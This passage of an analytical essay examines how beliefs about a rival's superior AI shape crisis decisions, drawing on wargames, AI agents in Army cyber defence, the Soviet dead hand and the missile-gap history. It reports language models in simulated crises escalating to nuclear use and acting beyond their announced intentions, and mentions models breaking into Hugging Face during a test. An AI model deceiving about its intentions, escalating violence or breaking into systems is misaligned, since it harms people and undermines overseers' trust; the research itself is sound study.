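Of the groups in these studies, the teams with only a vulnerability most resemble leaders who think a rival's software is better than their own. Their enemy could disarm them with a cyberattack, and they couldn't do the same in return. None of these teams used nuclear weapons, and in the second crisis they were the least likely of the four groups to put their nuclear forces on alert. The argument about fear of imminent attack suggests the opposite, that they should have been the most tempted to strike first. About 60 per cent of the players in these teams said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 48 per cent said so in the second.

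The players' explanations show why the argument failed here. One said the team had not used its nuclear weapons because "we didn't think we'd be able to". The hack would have stopped a first strike as well as a retaliatory one. In the earlier calculation, a rival's AI made striking first more tempting if it could find the leader's forces, but less so if it could also blunt the leader's strike. These teams were in the second situation. A rival whose AI can find submarines but can't stop them from firing would put the leader in the first situation, so the restraint in these games is weak evidence about how a leader would react to AI that is good at finding weapons.

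Many teams with a vulnerability also took dangerous steps to ensure that a hack could not stop them from retaliating. They gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch. One team, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State successfully attacked the command system, even without a nuclear attack, and planned to let Other State know. The team was giving up control to make its threat more believable, much as Schelling's theory suggests. Under such orders, a commander who mistook an ordinary computer failure for a hack could start a nuclear war.

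Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, but all of them had an exploit. This is unlikely to be luck. If half of all teams had an exploit and it made no difference, this would happen only about once in 500 times. The evidence on alerts is weaker. In the first crisis, about 40 per cent of teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28 per cent of the others, but the gap has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

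The exploit also encouraged attacks with other weapons. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on hacking the command system, and 19 of the 39 also planned attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had predicted something like this, because a hack that may stop working at any moment gives its owner a reason to attack while it still works. For the same reason, a leader who expects a rival's AI lead to be short has reason to fear that the rival will attack before the lead ends.

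In Powell's analysis of missile defence, the side with the advantage becomes more willing to run risks. If AI works the same way, the greater danger in a crisis may come from the leader who believes their own AI is better. A leader who reads the AI page would then be right to worry about what the rival's government has read about its own AI.

The players were also much more confident in their own hacking than they had reason to be. The descriptions included the same doubts about the exploit as about the vulnerability, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second crisis, about 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. One of these teams, which had no vulnerability either, planned to deter a nuclear attack by hacking Other State's command system.

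Participants in the experiment with the AI page may not believe that the rival's AI is better, or may assume that their own side has something secret that is just as good. Leaders may do the same with real intelligence reports. A finding that the page had no effect would mean little if most participants had ignored it.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose an unrealistically powerful hack because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave in a crisis. If even a hack this strong had changed nothing, weaker ones probably wouldn't have either. But this makes it risky to apply the results to a modest advantage, such as software that helps a rival's staff plan a little faster. No one played the enemy, so teams never saw how Other State would react to a hack, and the second crisis began the same way whatever they had done in the first.

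The games kept the two states' forces equal, but the researchers asked players how their plans would have changed if Other State had been stronger or weaker. In the first crisis, most answers suggested that inequality in either direction would increase the incentive to attack with conventional forces, though fewer did in the second. This hints that facing a stronger rival does not automatically make people timid. But players were guessing about their own behaviour, and the question was about overall strength, not AI.

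No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 per cent did in the second, even though Other State had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Many players said they would accept almost any other outcome to avoid nuclear war. One player who pushed for using the weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team. A real leader might face the same resistance, or might have chosen a cabinet that agrees.

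### Exercises about falling behind in AI

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise the president of the United States in a discussion led by someone playing the National Security Advisor. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. It began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party was about to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said its own system had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support.

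Participants first debated whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. An analyst writing the AI page has to judge the same kind of claims, but the exercise added a deadline.

Participants' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which could have made relations with China less stable and would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI threatening humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Others gave more weight to the safety risks and were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

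Participants brought these beliefs with them, so the exercise can't show that the beliefs caused the advice. Someone who already distrusted China might have found it easy to believe in a first-mover advantage because it justified the policy they wanted. Jack Snyder described Kennedy's reasoning about Cuba similarly. RAND could test whether the beliefs affect the advice by giving half the groups an intelligence estimate that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead for decades, and the other half an estimate that its rivals would catch up within a year.

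RAND's exercises had a different purpose. Girven, writing in the newsletter of RAND's work on AGI, describes them as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy debate that is still largely speculative. The participants feared that China would reach a powerful technology first, whereas a leader in a crisis over an island would fear that China's leaders already had better advice. In the exercises, an aggressive response could mean easing energy regulations for data centres as well as confronting China.

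In a board game about the AI race, teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, or technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The developers say this concern has grown over time. This behaviour resembles preventive war. But "sometimes" could mean two games in a hundred or thirty, and players who know the game will end in an hour may be quicker to start a war than people who have to live in the country afterwards.

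The Carnegie Endowment (2024) imagined an AI adviser in the National Security Council during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It suggested that the effects on decisions might be even greater if the United States knew that its adversaries had similar technology. This suggestion concerns similar AI rather than better AI, but it is still useful because knowing about a rival's AI might affect an American president's decisions even if the two systems gave equally good advice.

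On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees took part in an exercise on AI and cyberattacks, which CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes. In the scenario, Defense One (2026) reported, China had effectively cut off Taiwan without calling it a blockade, and American intelligence suspected Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that would carry American forces. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

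The most interesting part isn't public because the organisers asked reporters to leave so that the lawmakers could speak more freely. Lawmakers with neutral views on the subject would also have been hard to find that month, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Xi had given a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global order in AI.

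An exercise like this could include the experiment with the AI page at almost no extra cost. One exercise would have far too few players on its own, but its results could be pooled with those from other exercises that used the same briefings.

If Schneider and colleagues' 580 players were split into two groups and each played alone, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share who ordered a strike. Teams are much more like real cabinets, but the same 580 people in teams would make only 115 decisions, and the difference would have to be about 26 points to have the same chance of being detected.

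## Leaning on one's own AI when a rival's seems better

A leader who fears being too slow can also hand more of the decision to machines. This could mean letting software cut off a network under attack without human approval, or choosing only from options a model has drafted. At the extreme, it could mean automating the order to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Delegating to AI saves time, but a leader who thinks the rival's AI is better would be delegating to a system they believe is worse. Relying on it more makes sense only where a quick answer matters more than a good one. Doing so may also make the leader easier to predict. League and Dawson (2026) suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that a state could better predict an adversary's decisions if it knew which models the adversary used, and for what. If the leader relies on a model that anyone can download, the rival can run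 its own copy to see what it would recommend.

### Letting software fight back

The U.S. Army discussed this kind of delegation on 27 April 2026, in an exercise at the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the scenario, set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary's AI launched repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Executives from 14 technology companies suggested responses, and officers and officials questioned them.

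The discussion turned to AI agents, software that takes actions itself instead of only advising. Brandon Pugh, who advises the Secretary of the Army on cyber matters, asked afterwards whether how much humans are involved should depend on the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in wartime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents.

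A simple calculation shows why the answer might depend on the situation. Suppose an agent detects what looks like an attack on the network that runs a port. If the attack is real and the agent waits for an officer's approval, the damage is 20. If the alarm is false and the agent cuts off the network without asking, the damage is 1. Suppose also that the officer would always recognise a false alarm. The agent should act alone if the chance that the alarm is real, p, satisfies

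20p > 1 − p

which means p must be above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If 1 in 100 alarms is real in peacetime, the agent should wait. If 1 in 10 is real in a crisis, it should act.

A leader who overestimates the rival's AI will believe that more of the alarms are real, and so will let the agents act without the officer too early. A false alarm can also do more damage in a crisis, because cutting off the port could delay troop ships or look to the rival like preparation for an attack. If that damage is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and the agent should wait for the officer after all.

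The exercise offers some evidence, but it had no control group and nobody played a head of government. Its premise was that the adversary's AI was faster than human defenders, not that it was better than American AI. The executives also had a financial interest in the answer, because the Army planned to buy some of the tools they suggested and test them with two cyber defence units.

Army Cyber Command has kept moving towards delegating work to AI. By October it had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). Eubank said the same month that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). Officials had told reporters that the April exercise was about securing the Army's own networks (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to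 map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). But documents cited in Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. An agent that attacks a rival's networks during a crisis could escalate the crisis without any leader having decided to.

U.S. Army researchers designed an experimental system, COA-GPT, to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, and the Army included it in a large exercise in California in July 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*). A commander would still choose among the system's plans, but a staff that has written no plan of its own has little to compare them with.

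### The dead hand

Soviet leaders delegated part of a far more dangerous decision, whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They feared that American missiles would kill them before they could give the order, so in 1985 they put the Perimeter system, or "dead hand", on duty. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected an attack and the General Staff did not answer, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They would fire special rockets that flew across the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version with no people in it but decided against it.

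Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the "dead hand" nuclear retaliation system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely. Suppose a leader gets a warning of an American attack. Launching on a false alarm would do 100 units of harm, and failing to retaliate against a real attack would do 25. The leader should launch only if the chance that the warning is real is above 100/125, or 80 per cent. If the dead hand makes retaliation nearly certain anyway, so that waiting during a real attack does 5 units of harm instead of 25, the threshold rises to 100/105, or about 95 per cent.

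In return, the Soviet Union accepted a new risk of starting a war by mistake. If the sensors had misread something during a crisis while communications were down, the decision would have fallen to officers who knew almost nothing beyond the sensor readings.

Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by Payne, suggest that automated systems can also make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could not deter the Americans in this way and could only reassure Soviet leaders.

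Rendall and colleagues treat the dead hand, Perimeter, as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The teams in the hacking games who planned to automate their launch similarly feared that an enemy would stop them from retaliating. But Perimeter's machines only had to detect explosions and a dead telephone line. Software that judges for a leader whether the rival is bluffing over the island would have a much harder task.

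### What the models did in simulated crises

Payne's simulated nuclear crises give some idea of the answers such a leader might get. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

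Payne loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology but a much smaller army.

| | State Alpha | State Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Army divisions | 16 | 140 |
| Nuclear warheads | 1,944 | 347 |
| Accuracy of missiles and bombers | High | Moderate |
| Leader | Cautious, worried about looking weak | Unpredictable, tolerant of risk |
| Intelligence about the opponent | Moderate, with significant gaps | High on capabilities, moderate on intentions |

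Alpha's superiority was in weapons, and neither profile mentions AI decision support, so Beta does not represent a leader who has been told that a rival has better AI. Beta also had better intelligence about its opponent. Alpha was weaker militarily only in conventional forces, and it had more than five times as many warheads as Beta.

Each model played both states, and Payne reports that its style did not change with the role. Claude did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini was erratic as either state. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. Alpha, always the aggressor, won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which is too close to half to show that its position helped.

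At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into a full exchange. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. This should worry a leader who fears a faster rival. If they think the rival will act within hours, they may well tell their own AI so and get more aggressive advice as a result. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference.

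### Whether the game made the models escalate

Both the instructions and the scoring in Payne's games discouraged restraint. In one scenario, players were warned that backing down would make allies defect, and in another, both were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Territory moved towards the side that chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so a player that made concessions while its opponent attacked would usually lose. The games therefore can't show whether the models would be as aggressive for a leader who had not set them such a contest.

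A small test by League and Dawson at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supports the same conclusion. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

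They ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in a second way. Players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the move format separately.

Still, a leader's situation in a crisis is more like the third version of the game than the first. The leader asks an adviser how to keep the island, not what a country in this situation might do, and that request contains the kind of goal that came before nuclear use in the test.

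Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by Schelling and others, are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private meetings that are not in the training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model could have learned mostly coercive strategies and use them only when there is something to win.

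Changing the wording of a request can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tested a small model, Mistral-7B, in a game where it played eight countries for 14 simulated days. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Making the model write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 per cent.

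Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. But it also makes the advice easier to predict for a rival with a copy of the model.

These results come from ten runs of each version with one weak model, and the newest models may react differently. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a calmer adviser might simply be one that gives up the island. Fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the score, so the people who write the request have a lot of influence. An aide who favours a strike could word the question to get a strike recommended, and the leader might take the answer for an independent opinion.

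### Why the models can't stand in for leaders

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames. A wargame is meant to bring out human judgement, including habits and professional instincts that players may not know they have, while games between models produce data about models. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal little about how people would fight a war, but they want to study them because they expect teams of people and AI to make more of these decisions in future.

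Models can differ considerably from the people they imitate. An early study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 214 national security experts, playing a game in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated whole teams in the same game. An American aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only ten and nine.

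The simulated teams also hardly ever disagreed. Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what a team chose. These models are long out of date, and current ones may play a character much better. But a model whose choices don't depend on whether its character is a pacifist can't show how Xi Jinping would react to a page about American AI. Even a model that imitated him convincingly would not face a real leader's risk of losing office or dying in the war.

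Games between models can show what advice a leader might get and whether it changes with the briefing. Researchers could give a model the same crisis thousands of times, with and without the page about the rival's AI, and count how often it recommended a strike. This would cost very little, while the same experiment on people would take hundreds of officials. But the results would apply only to that model. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a precise but wrong answer. To find the bias, researchers would need to test other models and compare them all with something outside the models.

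### Whether people would follow the advice

Leaders can err by accepting a machine's bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting its good advice (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* describes a deadly example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, under great stress, rejected their computer system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

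That study, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most trials they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

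The researchers measured the two mistakes in the easier trials, where participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice from the AI | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice from the AI | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

These percentages are shares of all the trials in the comparison, whether the advice was right or wrong. After adjusting for factors such as practice scores, the researchers estimate that about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed the AI when it was wrong. Both groups ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But some people who kept their first answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.

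Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI hardly mattered to them. Training may explain why they differed from the public, but the study can't prove it because the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025.

Both mistakes are probably more likely in a crisis than in aircraft identification, because the AI's answer is harder to check. A cadet can look at the wing again, but a leader has no picture guide to show whether the rival is bluffing. Better AI may make the first mistake worse, because people check a system less when it is nearly always right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy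 varied.

Nobody seems to have tested how believing that a rival has better AI affects leaders' trust in their own. Leaders might rely on their own AI more, thinking that only AI can keep up with the rival's, or less, because they see it as inferior. The human teams in Lamparth and colleagues' game provide weak evidence that people may not adjust at all. Some teams read that their own AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so, with no detectable effect on their choices, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

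The experiment with the AI page could measure delegation directly. Every participant would have an AI adviser that recommended a move, and in half of the rounds the recommendation would be bad. Participants would also decide whether to let the software answer an attack without their approval. If those who had read that the rival's AI was better accepted more bad recommendations, or more often let the software respond without approval, the belief would be making them delegate more. That might raise the risk of war even if none of them became more aggressive.

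## The missile gap, Berlin and Cuba, 1957–1962

Some leaders have faced real crises while believing they were behind, although nobody assigned them that belief at random. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. They were wrong, and in 1961 American satellites showed that the United States was well ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then faced a rival who knew how far behind he was. Little more than a year after the Americans revealed this publicly, he had sent nuclear missiles to Cuba and agreed to remove them.

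### How the gap appeared

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. The next month the Gaither committee gave President Eisenhower a secret report on how vulnerable the United States was. Its main warning, according to Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, was of a "year of maximum danger" when a surprise missile attack might leave the United States unable to retaliate in strength. Kaplan, speaking on a panel in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, remembered the year as 1961. Americans who accepted the warning feared for their second-strike capability, much as Chinese researchers do when they write about American AI.

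US estimates of the Soviet missile force changed far more than the force itself did. Early in 1957, before Sputnik, the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have one or a few intercontinental missiles ready to fire in 1961, according to the historian John Prados. Kaplan recalled that analysts were soon predicting about 200. In early 1960 the official estimate was 35. The Soviet Union actually had four in 1961, so the earliest estimate was the most accurate. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) puts the force at about a dozen at the start of 1960, still far below the later forecasts.

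The analysts had little evidence, so they relied on what they assumed the Soviet Union wanted. They first predicted that it would have 500 bombers. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many, other analysts concluded that the Soviets must be building 500 missiles instead. The Air Force had a strong incentive to agree because it wanted money for its own missiles. Its officers showed slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and said it could be hiding a missile, which nobody could disprove.

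Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He could also check whether the Americans believed him, because a US Army colonel who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff could see the American estimates and was selling secrets to the Soviets. In December 1959, Khrushchev proposed cutting the Soviet armed forces by at least a million men and spending the money on the civilian economy. He later admitted that his first intercontinental missiles had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", as quoted in Weapons and Warfare.

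### Eisenhower, Kennedy and Berlin

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because his U-2 spy planes had found so little evidence of it over the Soviet Union. He resisted the large build-up that his critics wanted, but could not explain why without revealing the flights. In 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, refused to tell senators what the latest estimate contained. Senator Stuart Symington then asked him to divide 36 by 12, and when Dulles answered, the New York Times reported that he had conceded a Soviet lead of three to one. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap looked much the same.

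Those who believed in the gap included Symington, the columnist Joseph Alsop and Senator John F. Kennedy, who used it in his campaign for president. They mostly asked for more missiles, and for forces that could survive a Soviet attack. The build-up went ahead even after Kennedy became president and learned that the gap did not exist. The Joint Chiefs wanted 2,000 Minuteman missiles and the White House wanted 600. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, chose 1,000 and told Kennedy that this was the lowest number the chiefs would accept.

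The belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles clearly affected American budgets, but its effect in a crisis is harder to judge because the people who held it most firmly were not running the country. The closest test came over West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied deep inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that they leave within six months. Eisenhower kept them there, Khrushchev let the deadline pass, and in September 1959 he visited the United States as Eisenhower's guest. Khrushchev knew throughout that he was behind in missiles, though much of the American public thought he was ahead.

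Craig and Radchenko, who worked from Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev repeatedly put the chance of a general war over Berlin at about 5 per cent. By the critical risk formula, that was worth accepting only if war would be less than 20 times as bad as backing down, with both measured against winning. He seems to have thought war would be worse than that. He found the Western troops in Berlin humiliating, but he did not want a nuclear war over them, and he liked to tell a story about an officer who shot himself out of shame after breaking wind at a ball. In January 1959 he sent a colleague to Washington to explain that his demand over Berlin was not an ultimatum. The formula explains this retreat better than it explains the demand, although a leader risks fairly little by making a demand he expects to be able to withdraw.

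Khrushchev renewed the demand when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. Kennedy refused and reinforced the American troops in Europe. In August East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving but left the Western troops in the city, and Khrushchev never carried out his threat.

Kennedy probably no longer thought he was behind when he stood firm over Berlin in 1961. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told WGBH that the two of them had concluded by February or March that the gap was in America's favour, though the official estimate did not reflect this until September. Timothy Naftali, who has written several books on Khrushchev, thinks that a revised estimate in June helped Kennedy to answer firmly, while Prados thinks it changed very little. Eisenhower had also stood firm while doubting the gap. Since Kennedy had mostly abandoned the belief by the time he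 did the same, neither president had to choose between Berlin and war while really believing in the gap.

### Gilpatric's speech

In September 1961, U.S. intelligence lowered its estimate of Soviet launchers that could reach the United States to between 10 and 25, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and said there were about 50. The estimate also included 250 to 300 shorter-range Soviet launchers, most of them within range of America's European allies. The United States had about 6,000 nuclear warheads in total and the Soviet Union about 300, according to the Atlantic Council's *Thinking Global*.

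On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric gave a speech about this superiority to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the Iron Curtain did not hide enough to make Americans believe the Kremlin's boasts, and that a Soviet nuclear attack would be "an act of self-destruction" (quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*). Time's *Our Real Strength* noted that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. In a 1986 interview, Gilpatric connected the speech to both Berlin and talks with NATO allies (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*).

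Naftali points out that Kennedy had a private channel to Khrushchev, yet nobody in the administration suggested using it to tell him that the bluff had failed. In Naftali's view, the public speech left Khrushchev without a national security strategy. Khrushchev told the Presidium, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that the Americans would now use their strength to frighten others into concessions, as he had been doing. He decided to put pressure on the United States around the world rather than keep quiet until his new missiles were ready.

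Khrushchev had always known that he was behind, but from the speech he learned that the Americans knew it too and were willing to say so. His behaviour before and after the speech is therefore evidence about two different situations. He bluffed while he thought the Americans might overrate his forces. Once he knew they did not, he had to find real weapons or give up some of his ambitions.

Some of what Khrushchev did next did not depend on the speech. Nine days after it, the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded, but he had decided before 5 July to resume nuclear testing. He had also raised the idea of missiles in Cuba in an April 1961 letter to Kennedy, comparing them with American bases near Soviet borders.

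### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

Khrushchev put his plan for Cuba to the Presidium on 21 May 1962, and it agreed three days later. The plan grew to about 50,000 military personnel and five nuclear missile regiments, according to The New York Review of Books. Each regiment had eight launchers, making 40 in all. The September estimate was that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers at home, so 40 more in Cuba would have made the land-based missile force that could hit America 2.6 to 5 times as large.

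The main evidence that Khrushchev wanted to repair the nuclear balance is that he had plenty of shorter-range missiles but few that could cross an ocean. Moving some of the shorter-range missiles to Cuba was a quick and cheap solution. Western scholars favoured this explanation before they could read Soviet records, which support it less than they expected. On 25 October 1962 Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Soviet Union could strike the United States from its own territory, and five days later he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that the missiles in Cuba had little military importance. But by then he was giving them up, so he was unlikely to call them essential.

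The defence of Cuba is the motive with the best documentary evidence. The notes of the May meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), introduce the subject as "How to help Cuba so that it can remain firm". Khrushchev had good reason to expect an attack. The CIA had backed a failed invasion in 1961, and a covert American programme, Operation Mongoose, was trying to bring down Fidel Castro's government. After reading some of the Mongoose files in 1989, McNamara admitted that in the Cuban government's place he might well have expected an American invasion, as Thomas Blanton recounts in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (2024). Khrushchev's son-in-law, a newspaper editor, met Kennedy in January 1962 and reported, in *Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington* (1962), that Kennedy had compared the Cuban revolution with the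 Hungarian uprising of 1956, which Soviet troops had crushed.

Defending Cuba does not explain why Khrushchev chose missiles that could reach Washington. Sending troops and announcing a defence treaty would have deterred an invasion with much less risk. The same notes also contain the sentence "This will be an offensive policy", but they are only fragments jotted down by an official, so it is hard to know whether Khrushchev meant a military offensive or a political one.

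Naftali thinks Khrushchev also wanted leverage over Berlin. He told HistoryNet that Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles in November 1962, then make Kennedy choose between the brink of war and concessions on Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing. Khrushchev had told the West German ambassador to expect a crisis that month. Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, described a similar theory in a document quoted by H-Diplo, which shows that the American government suspected this plan. But Craig and Radchenko conclude from a Presidium discussion in January 1962 that Khrushchev was content with Berlin as it was, now that the Wall had stopped the refugees. Khrushchev told Novotný that he was talking about Berlin that autumn to distract the Americans from Cuba.

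Craig and Radchenko put more weight on prestige. Khrushchev thought that if the two superpowers were equals, the Soviet Union was entitled to missiles near America, since America had missiles in Turkey. This fits his letter of April 1961 and could explain why he preferred the missile plan to a treaty.

These motives are compatible, and the nuclear balance probably mattered to all of them. Khrushchev would have had less need to put missiles in Cuba if he had thought those at home were enough to deter Kennedy. He acted when he did because he feared for Cuba, and he chose nuclear missiles because his own nuclear force was weak. The claim that Gilpatric's speech caused the decision is weaker, because the decision came seven months later and Khrushchev had been thinking about missiles in Cuba before he heard the speech.

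### The retreat

An American U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. At a Presidium meeting that night, according to notes in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No. 60* (2022), Khrushchev said "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA" over Cuba, but feared that an American attack and a Soviet response could grow into a large war. He ordered most of the ships that had not yet reached Cuba to turn back.

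Three days later Khrushchev proposed giving up the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records his argument that "this is not capitulation", because "if we fire, they will also fire". All his colleagues agreed. On 27 October he also asked the United States to take its missiles out of Turkey, and Kennedy secretly promised to do so. Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms on 28 October and had his letter broadcast on Moscow radio, because he worried that a slower message might arrive after war had started.

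Khrushchev's decisions during the week fit the critical risk argument well. He thought that the chance of war had risen sharply and that war would be a catastrophe, and the US promise not to invade Cuba made retreat less damaging. He later told Novotný that saving Cuba had been his main aim and that he had won.

It is much less clear that being behind made Khrushchev retreat. Kennedy was ahead, and he was looking for a way out too. On 27 October he had a former United Nations official stand by to urge the UN secretary-general to propose the Turkish trade publicly, in case Kennedy needed to accept it without seeming to have proposed it. Even with as many warheads as Kennedy, Khrushchev would still have had reason to avoid a war that could destroy both countries.

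The United States also had much stronger naval and air forces around Cuba, and may have cared more about missiles so close to its coast. It had these advantages as well as nuclear superiority, so the Cuban crisis alone can't show which mattered most. Berlin helps a little, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces there and still did not get its way. In both crises the Soviet Union was trying to change the status quo, and it gave up most of its demand. If the side trying to change the status quo tends to back down, that would explain Khrushchev's retreats about as well as his shortage of missiles does.

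### Who wanted to strike first

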